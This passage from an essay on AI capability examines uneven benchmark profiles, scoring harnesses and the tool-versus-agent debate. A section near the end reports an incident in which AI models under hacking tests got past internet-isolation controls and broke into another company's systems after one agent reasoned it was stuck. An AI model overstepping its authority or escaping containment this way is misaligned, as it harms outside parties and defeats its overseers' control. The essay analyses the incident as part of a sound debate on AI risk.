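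The scale also can't measure how far a model surpasses the best human, because it ranks the model against people. Among the world's eight billion or so people, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A model that beat everyone would score at least that much, whether it answered one more question correctly than the best person or a thousand more.

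## Uneven abilities and the case against a single ranking

AI models don't combine abilities the way people do, so a model may do expert work on one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Researchers call this profile uneven or jagged. The name comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Consultants who used an AI model did much better on tasks it could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't.

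Uneven ability is the main evidence for the profile view. How much it undermines a single ranking depends on where the unevenness occurs and how large it is.

### Where abilities are uneven

A model can be strong in one domain and weak in another. VentureBeat (2026) quotes Stanford researchers who note that AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. According to TinyFish (2026), a leading model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. These results are from early 2026, and newer models may read clocks better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that a replaced model's failures are no evidence of what its successor can't do.

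Such examples can go out of date quickly. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave parts of a standard adult intelligence test to six older models, including GPT-4o. All six scored above the 99th percentile of people in working memory, but five were below the 1st percentile in visual reasoning. The researchers then wrote nine harder tests and gave them to six Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of these.

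| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Recognising a string of numbers | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string of numbers | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Sorting numbers | 61.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting numbers and letters | 50.0 | 100 | 100 |
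| Completing visual patterns | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

The newest model does equally well on the algebra puzzles in words and in pictures. Earlier models learned to solve them much sooner in words, a difference that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues stress. The newest model's clearest remaining weakness is finding what is missing from a picture.

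Models can also be uneven within one domain. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 earned 87.2% of the available credit on 615 business questions but gave a complete answer to only 47.6% of them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle game before making its first move, but scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that even a slight change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

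Finally, a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. VentureBeat reports that AI agents fail about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. An agent with that average might lack the ability to do a third of the tasks and solve the rest every time, or it might be unreliable, with a two-thirds chance of solving each task. With four attempts at each task, the first agent would still solve 67% of them, while the second would solve 99% at least once but only 20% all four times.

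Benchmark scores don't always distinguish these cases. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, given up to four attempts at each task, solved 99.2% of the tasks in a test of analysing compiled software. If the attempts were independent, its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 70% to 99.2%. The difference matters little to someone who can check the answers and try again, but a lot to someone who needs the right answer first time.

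### Measuring unevenness

Different scores on two tests don't by themselves show that an AI system's abilities are uneven. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both security benchmarks, but ExploitGym may just be harder. To tell which is the case, researchers need a standard of difficulty, and they usually base it on how hard people find the tasks.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index based on this idea. For each task, they calculate how far a model is above or below the human average:

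z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

They cap z at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate. The index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro is above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its J is 0.91. J measures how much a model's z-scores vary, not how high they are, so a model two standard deviations above the human average on every task would have a J of zero.

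The result depends on which people provide the average. The mathematics scores come from competition entrants, who are much better at mathematics than the general public. Compared with the public, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices 2.0 and 1.3. The tests also have maximum scores, so a model with perfect results on both would have a J of 0.47 however uneven its abilities were beyond that level. Morris and colleagues use these two tasks only to illustrate the method, but a longer list of tasks could have the same problems.

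*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead builds a penalty for unevenness into the overall score. It averages a model's scores across domains in many ways, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to even stricter ones, then averages the results. A system that scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another has an ordinary average of 62.5 but gets only about 50 on this measure, while a system that scores 62.5 in both still gets 62.5. The overall score doesn't show why a system did poorly, though, since one that scores 50 in everything would also get 50.

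### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence isn't linear, meaning that nobody can rank all intelligent beings on one scale without making arbitrary choices. They begin with the standard most people use, human-level intelligence. This standard has shifted, since people once considered chess a peak of human intellect and changed their minds when machines mastered it. It is also vague, because nobody has settled how much each human ability counts. Finally, they ask why humans should be the standard when apes presumably have general intelligence too.

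These are good objections to one mark on the scale, but not to the scale itself. People disagree about who is tall, and their standards have changed as populations have grown taller, but anyone with a tape measure can still rank people by height.

Their next premise is more damaging. They propose that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and that there are far too many possible goals and environments to weight without being arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an about equally plausible one would give a very different result. People look less general when the list of tasks is long enough. We can't detect electric fields in water or hover in place while dodging softballs, and almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

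This premise holds across all possible tasks, and Leike and Hutter's proofs support it. But most people who rank AI systems care about a smaller range, such as office work or scientific research. Within that range, reasonable measures can agree well. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compared rankings of AI models based on different pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.81. Its overall scale also correlated at 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models. Some of this agreement comes from using similar benchmarks, so a test of practical skills might change the order more. Still, these scales don't produce the wildly different results that the argument implies.

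The last premise is that nobody has shown that a single ability underlies the different skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have several more specific abilities rather than one all-purpose mechanism. For example, seeing a cluttered room correctly takes sophisticated processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Vision and verbal reasoning may belong to one "general intelligence" only because we decided to add them together.

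Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a single underlying ability remains unproven, but a ranking doesn't require one, as the example of cars showed. They also rely on Gardner's claim that different human skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. They say that a single number loses more information when correlations are weaker, but the correlations among AI models are strong.

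Their argument therefore rules out an exact, universal measure of intelligence, but not a rough ranking over a chosen range of tasks. They nearly accept such rankings when they concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

### How far one model can outrank another

A defender of the single scale can reply that the weights hardly matter when one system dominates or nearly dominates another. Each of the six Gemini models did at least as well on all nine tests as the model two releases earlier, so no choice of weights could reverse the order of those two. Between neighbouring releases, the newer model usually did worse on one test, by only one or two questions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched or beat 1.5 Pro on every test except finding what is missing from a picture. If the other eight tests were weighted equally,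 that test would need about 89% of the total weight to put 1.5 Pro ahead. The newest pair is closer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks below 3.0 Flash if completing patterns gets more than about 35% of the weight, which would be reasonable for some jobs.

Models from different companies can also have similar profiles. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems. The profiles had broadly the same shape, with language among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest, but differed in overall level. When profiles have the same shape, the system with the higher overall level tends to be stronger in every ability.

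The best rival models are harder to rank. According to Willison, Astra appears to beat Anthropic's Fable on most, but not all, of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. Developers also change which skills they emphasise. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between programming and science scores across 34 models, but DeepSeek's models went from being relatively strong in science to relatively strong in programming.

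Current models are harder to rank against people than against each other, because models and people each have clear advantages. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than the human average in mathematics but worse on visual puzzles, so whether it ranked above that average depended on how the two tasks were weighted. Gemini 3 Pro beat the average on both, so it ranked higher under any weighting of them. But two tasks are a tiny part of what people do, and when researchers added people to Epoch's index, they needed four axes to describe both groups well. Any overall ranking of current models and people therefore depends on a decision about which tasks matter.

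### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest describing AI as "strange intelligence", meaning intelligence that doesn't resemble our own. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves like us, and inwardly familiar if it also works like us. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest of all because it has a different design and no evolutionary history like ours.

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses a related term, "savant system", for a system that exceeds people in at least one ability but falls well below them in others. She applies it to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have a broad range of skills but some weaknesses that ordinary adults lack. She warns that if people expect AI to behave just like a human before it becomes superintelligent, superintelligence might catch them off guard, because a savant system might go from partly superhuman to superhuman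 in everything just by losing its weaknesses.

A machine that thinks in a completely alien way could still be ranked above people if it beat them at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that even on a linear scale, a machine could pass the human level without resembling a human, since different ways of thinking can reach the same level. They object that the scale has no well-defined top.

One practical conclusion they draw is that an absurd error doesn't show that a system lacks high general ability. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't perceive, although critics have taken these errors as proof that classifiers don't understand what they see. Optical illusions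 fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that humans are unintelligent.

A defender of the single scale can agree with this. Failing an easy task proves low ability only if a system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing above it, like the invented system X, and no real system does. The failure is still evidence about how the system will do on similar tasks. A model that misreads clocks may be a poor choice for reading pressure gauges, even if it excels at mathematics.

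A high score on one test doesn't establish broad ability. Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, from 7.8% to 30.2%. But on Witness, a private benchmark of similar games, it improved much less over Opus 4.8 and only tied with two other models. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-3, whose format was already public.

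However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far if they mean that a result on one task is no evidence about performance on others. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on the first should then score about 0.79 standard deviations above average on the second, give or take 0.6. The first score therefore helps predict the second, but the prediction can still be far off.

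### Profiles depend on the set-up

The ARC benchmarks show how fast a weakness can disappear, and how much its size depends on the test conditions. In ARC-AGI-2, a system infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced these patterns with games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people had solved all 135 environments when the benchmark came out in March 2026, while every leading model scored below 1%. Part of the gap came from the scoring rule, which squares the ratio of human moves to the model's moves. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human standard to solve a level gets 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A total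 of 25% could therefore mean that a model solved about a quarter of the levels in as few moves as the human standard, or all of them in twice as many.

The best official score then rose to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% with Opus 5 in July and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with both harnesses.

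| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort than with the standard harness at the highest, so much of what looked like weak reasoning was probably difficulty carrying earlier work forward. More effort didn't always help. With the standard harness, the score fell from 35.2% at no effort to 17.5% at low effort. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists this as a known kind of unevenness.

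The set-up can even reverse a ranking. Sol's official score of 7.8% is far below Opus 5's 30.2%, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings similar to those in the adapter. That doesn't prove Sol is better, because Opus 5 might also improve with a different set-up. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness. So comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

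A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of the task. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, therefore distinguishes harnesses built for it from general settings that any customer can use, and considers only the general settings fair. This rule is sensible because a general setting can also help with other tasks.

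Which harness to use also depends on the comparison. The standard harness treats all models alike, so it suits comparisons between models. The adapter seems closer to the conditions under which people played, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended.

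A capability profile should therefore state the set-up behind each score. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes going further by testing whether the pattern of scores stays the same when conditions change. An evaluator would measure ten abilities, change the conditions, measure them again and correlate the two sets of scores. If every score fell by half, the correlation would still be 1, so the evaluator would also have to report how much the scores changed overall.

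### Whether unevenness is shrinking

In Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' data, the gap between a model's best and worst tests fell from 67 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the newest model got everything right on four tests, so its best scores had no room to rise. The gap grew when measured as a ratio of error rates. The oldest model's error rate on its worst test was about 17 times its error rate on vocabulary, while the newest model's was about 38 times. The second ratio is unreliable because the newest model made only one vocabulary mistake, but the comparison shows that whether the gap shrank depends on how researchers measure it.

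The choice of tests also makes unevenness look more permanent than it is. Researchers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for models, and when models do well on one benchmark, researchers write another. They can therefore keep finding new examples of surprising failures even if such failures are becoming rarer.

Predictions about which weaknesses will last have a poor record. ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to solve the games, but Astra proved this wrong within six months. Morris and colleagues still expect AI to remain jagged, though they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds have different designs. They may well be right, but a single lasting advantage would make their prediction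 true, even one as minor as finding what is missing from a picture.

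## What it means to call an AI system a tool

People who think AI models are too uneven to rank often suggest calling them tools instead. But an uneven profile doesn't make something a tool, as Kelly's squirrel example showed. The tool view also implies that we should worry mainly about the people who use AI systems. Whether that is right depends partly on what "tool" means. It can mean an artefact built for a limited task, a system that gives answers but doesn't act on them, or a technology whose effects depend mainly on its users and their institutions.

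### Limited tools, advisory tools and normal technology

Much of AI consists of limited tools, like a bread knife. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) sorted published results on more than 20,000 AI tasks, ranging from sharpening video to predicting the properties of molecules. They criticize policy debates for treating language models as if they were all of AI, when a program that predicts the shapes of proteins needs different tests and poses different risks from one that writes text.

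Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the idea of an advisory tool well known. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. He complained that it assumed advanced AI would be an agent. On his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best by some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and some alternatives, and the user decides what to do.

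Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it doesn't do the driving, and a user who dislikes a route can ask for another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick people, because it isn't trying to achieve anything by what it displays. He also thought nearly all software could run this way. IBM's Watson answered questions on a television quiz show, but its operators could just as well have had it list its best guesses and their scores.

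*Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans, curing all diseases and killing everyone. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both to its user, who would presumably reject the second.

In the third and broadest meaning, calling AI a tool means that it is a normal technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so they aren't calling AI unimportant. They object to treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that use it, and the spread of those products. Language models are an invention, a code editor based on one is a product,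 and the product begins to spread when individuals use it to make simple apps. A model can improve overnight, but companies may need years to change how they work. According to Aalborg University's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep people in control.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model condenses what millions of people have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi, the critic of g and one of the paper's four authors, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval"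 on his weblog (Shalizi, 2025).

A system can be a tool in one of these senses but not in another. A self-driving car is built for a limited task, but it takes actions rather than only giving answers. A chatbot without access to other software only gives answers, but it will discuss almost any subject. Electricity is a normal technology, but it isn't built for any particular task. AI can also resemble a social technology and still be unsafe or hard to control. Farrell and colleagues themselves point out that central banks reduced the economy to a few key figures and so overlooked the growing trouble in the housing market that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

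### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how tools could do everything people expect of a superintelligence. Drexler calls his model "comprehensive AI services", where a service is anything a system does for a client, such as translating a letter or designing an engine part. In this model, AI eventually outperforms people at practically every task, but many separate systems do the work and none has to be a general agent.

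One of the services develops new services. For instance, a hospital might want a program that reads a new kind of scan. One system would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, others would design, train and test the program, and another would monitor it in use. The finished program would be able to read scans but not build AI systems. On this account, general intelligence belongs to the services as a whole, because together they can produce a competent system for any task that comes up.

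Drexler points out that developers can separate the AI system that learns from the one that does the work. People tend to assume the two are the same, because a person does both. Developers can pool the experience of a whole fleet of self-driving cars, amounting to millions of miles a day, train a better driving program on it, and send that program to every car. The program in the car doesn't need to learn on the road. A developer can also test a stable product more thoroughly than one that keeps changing.

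An AI system can know about many subjects and still do only one task. An excellent translator would benefit from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, since any of them might come up in a text. But if developers reward a translation system for accuracy and for using little computation, those rewards don't favour computation on anything except the text. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

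Drexler's model also includes an intelligence explosion. AI can gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, so it can speed up that research. Better AI would then speed it up further. I. J. Good described a machine that designs a better machine, but in Drexler's model the improvement happens across a whole industry, and no program has to rewrite itself. So someone can hold the tool view and still expect very fast progress.

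Such a collection of systems is hard to rank on a single scale. Each system might rank low for general capability, as a chess program does, even if the collection outperformed people at everything. If the collection could respond quickly enough, it would pass the test that Bostrom says the scientific community fails. A society could therefore have superhuman capability without containing a superhuman system.

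Drexler warns that AI services could help malicious people, make addictive products more addictive, and make it easier to build dangerous agents. He also says that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. He thinks the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable, but that how people will use them remains a problem.

He presents the model partly as a description of AI development and partly as a recommendation. It has held up better as a recommendation. Developers could build AI this way, but since 2019 the leading companies have put much of their effort into single models that do many kinds of work.

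### The argument for the tool view

No one author defends exactly the following argument, but it connects the main claims that supporters of the tool view make.

1. Success at one task is not a step towards general intelligence.
2. A system's performance is specific to the tasks its developers prepared it for.
3. A system's goals come from its users.
4. So the risks of AI lie in how people use and deploy it.

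The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defended the first premise in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of several fallacies she lists in AI research is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. A chart of the monkey's height would show steady progress, even though climbing trees will never get it to the Moon.

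Chess programs fit the comparison well. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but its methods turned out to be of little use for conversation or housework. However, Mitchell argues only that one success doesn't prove progress towards general intelligence. A particular success may still be a step towards it, depending on how the system succeeded.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two approaches to building AI in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In a task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task, much as engineers had to design a different appliance for every use of electricity. In a generalisation-based approach, a system learns from broad experience and can then do new tasks with little or no further training. Ngo's example of the second approach was OpenAI's early language models, which learned to predict the next word in a text and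 could then do many other things. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are scornful of how quickly language models went from a technical improvement in machine translation to the supposed road to general intelligence. Yet that history also counts against the first premise, because a method that engineers developed for translation turned out to be good for programming too.

The second premise has some support in how people use AI. Kerry and Mishra report that most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging are specialised, and that companies have kept releasing separate models for weather forecasting, speech and mathematics. But they also cite surveys in which general models are rapidly taking over work that specialised systems used to do, such as fraud detection. And the large general factor in AI benchmark scores would be hard to explain if performance were specific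 to each task.

Supporters of the tool view can more easily defend a weaker version of the premise, that abilities generalise across tests but not automatically to jobs. Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product based on it is useful. A model may answer law exam questions very well and still be a poor legal assistant, because a lawyer also needs it to find the right files and keep track of deadlines.

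Ngo's best example against the task-based approach is running a large company. Nobody can train an AI on millions of ten-year attempts to run a company, so a good AI chief executive would have to apply skills learned elsewhere. In 2019 comments on Drexler's report, Ngo called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Drexler could answer that a person can remain chief executive and use separate AI services for forecasting, drafting and analysis. He argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Whether that is true depends largely on how much a human decision-maker slows a company down.

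### Whether advisory tools can compete with agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents because they want results rather than advice. For example, people want directions only so they can reach a destination, and most would be happier if the car drove itself.

The main economic argument against requiring human approval is that it takes time. If approval takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, approval takes up a larger share of the total, even if people work exactly as before. Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours of analysis for a new strategy and its board takes 10 hours to discuss it. Removing the board would save about 1% of the time. But if AI cuts the analysis to one hour, the board's 10 hours become 91% of the total. The company may still prefer to wait,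 since a 10-hour delay matters far less than avoiding a terrible strategy, but a trading firm that competes over fractions of a second can't wait for human approval.

Human approval doesn't always improve decisions either. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the programs suggested moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

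Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. The simplest reason given is that an agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more. That is true of the best possible agent, but a real one has to learn when acting is a bad idea, and it may learn this by doing damage.

Another argument is that systems learn faster if they can choose what to look at as they go. Suppose a 1,024-metre cable has a break, and each test shows whether the break is before or after a chosen point. A system that picks each point after seeing the previous result can find the right metre in 10 tests, by halving the remaining length each time. If it had to choose all the points in advance, it would need 1,023 tests to be sure.

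*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposts the relevant part of his essay, contains a possible answer. If more data would help, a tool can recommend what to collect and explain why, and a person can collect it. The cable would still take only 10 tests if a person ran them. The advantage comes from choosing the tests, and a tool can recommend a test as easily as an agent can carry it out. But this only works when a person has few choices to approve. Training a large model involves too many choices for anyone to check each one, so the system has to make them itself or do without them.

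Karnofsky answers two other objections there. The first is that an AI that improves itself must be an agent. He suggests that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. The second is that people will build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replies that someone who releases a powerful agent out of greed is already ignoring ordinary caution, and probably wouldn't bother with a theory of safe agents either. That is a fair criticism of the Singularity Institute's plan, but in making it Karnofsky concedes that people may build agents even if tools are safer.

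A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay describes how a tool comes to act on its own in ordinary work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. His motive is not competition for power but having other things to do.

Advice can also be dangerous when people follow it without understanding it. In *Tools versus agents*, the user could reject the plan to kill everyone because the plan was clear. But the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, whom Gwern cites, warns that a summary might leave out a plan's most important drawback or describe it in the most attractive way. The more reliable a system has been, the less carefully people will check its advice. Even Google Maps affects the world through its users. When thousands of drivers follow the same recommendation, they can fill a quiet street with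 traffic.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move to agents. Even so, the commercial prediction has held up well, as the spread of coding agents shows. The argument about intelligence is harder to assess, because developers have improved models while also giving them more freedom to act.

None of this shows that agents have ultimate goals of their own. A user can give an agent a goal just as she can ask a tool a question. But agents choose many intermediate goals, much as a friend asked to drive someone to the airport by noon chooses the route and whether to speed. The third premise is therefore true at best of the goals agents start with.

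### A protein predictor and a coding agent

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, is close to an ideal case for the tool view. It predicts the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. Kerry and Mishra use it as their example of AI built for a defined set of tasks. It learned from structures that scientists had already worked out, and improving it would not bring it closer to doing an unrelated task such as writing a contract. It outputs a shape, and researchers decide whether to design a drug or publish a paper.

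All three premises and the conclusion hold. If somebody used a structure predicted by AlphaFold to design a poison, we would ask about that person's intentions and who gave them access. AlphaFold's accuracy makes it more useful to its users, including the poisoner, without making it more likely to do something they didn't ask for. Tools can therefore become more dangerous as they improve.

A user might ask a general coding agent, of the kind companies were selling in 2026, to find out why a program crashes and fix it. The agent opens files, guesses the cause, changes some code, runs the program and tries something else if it still crashes. The same agent could analyse a company's sales or build a website, because so much work can be done by writing and running programs. So it isn't a limited tool, and it isn't an advisory one either, because it runs the programs itself.

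Requiring approval for every command would make an agent more advisory. This is Karnofsky's separation between calculating and executing, and it is still technically easy. But an agent might issue 300 commands in an afternoon, and a user who has approved the first 50 without problems is unlikely to study the next 250. Companies can instead limit what the agent can access, which protects the rest of their systems without constant supervision.

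An AI agent is still a normal technology in some respects. Companies decide what it can access, users decide what to ask for, and courts decide who pays for any damage. Its economic effects may well take years to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. All of this can be true of a system that acts on its own. A horse, for example, is an agent, and its effects on farming depended on ploughs, roads and the price of oats.

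Farrell and colleagues would resist the comparison with an animal. They say people and other animals can perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models and set themselves new goals. They accept that a machine could do all this in principle, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it, and that making large models larger wouldn't turn them into agents. A coding agent clearly acts and responds to what happens. It also drops a guess when the program keeps crashing, which looks like revising a model, at least within the task. It is more doubtful that it sets new goals, since everything it does in the example serves the user's request.

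Farrell and Shalizi may be right that scale alone doesn't produce an agent. Developers also trained models to complete long tasks and connected them to software that lets them act. But a large model is still the main component of the resulting agent, so the comparison with a library catalogue no longer covers the whole system. AlphaFold also fits their account badly, because it summarises measurements of proteins rather than human culture. They note that they play down protein folding by emphasising language models. AlphaFold is the clearest example of a limited tool, yet it is much less of a cultural technology than the coding agent, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

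### When agents exceed their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got past controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the incident in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

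This is a serious problem for the third premise. OpenAI gave the models their tasks, but nobody there asked them to attack another company. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), one agent wrote "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" before it broke out, which suggests that it was still pursuing its assignment and had chosen a forbidden way to complete it. Similarly, an employee who breaks into a rival's office to meet a sales target is still pursuing his assigned goal, but we wouldn't say that the burglary was his manager's idea.

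The main defences of the tool view came out before the incident. In one of them, published in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". The incident doesn't refute that claim if "self-motivated" means having ultimate goals of one's own. But the claim is less reassuring than it seemed, since a system without such goals can still do things that nobody authorised.

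The Foundation for American Innovation's title suggests a reply that would suit the tool view. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that is to be expected in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, such as a nuclear power station. Small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. When a reactor overheats, people investigate the valves, the training and the management, without attributing motives to the reactor. A similar investigation here would focus on OpenAI, which decided to run the tests, reduced the models' safeguards for them, and was responsible for the controls that failed.

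That is a good account of OpenAI's responsibility, but the models differ from steam in a reactor. Steam escapes through a crack if there is one, while the models did something closer to looking for cracks and trying another method when the first one failed. Engineers who protect a system against accidents can often estimate how likely each failure is, but those who protect it against an intelligent opponent have to expect an attack on its weakest point. A developer that tests capable agents has to plan for both.

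Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice still partly holds despite this objection. Their essay analyses accidents and misalignment as well as misuse. In the outline reproduced in Stephens's post on *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Better-protected systems at Hugging Face would have helped whether the intruder was a person or a model. But if agents can exceed their instructions, managing users isn't enough, and developers also need to know what a model is likely to do when it gets stuck. The conclusion that risk lies *only* in use and deployment doesn't hold for the agents that OpenAI was testing, although it does for AlphaFold.

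*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mostly because people would like it to be true, and the critic admits to wanting this too. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence against the essay's claims.

### An uneven agent

Whether a system acts is a separate question from how many dimensions its capability has. The examples in each column of this table could use the same underlying software.

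| | Capability has one main dimension | Capability has many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A chess program that suggests moves to a person | A chatbot that answers questions about law, medicine and programming |
| Agent | The chess program playing its own games online | A coding agent built on the chatbot's model |

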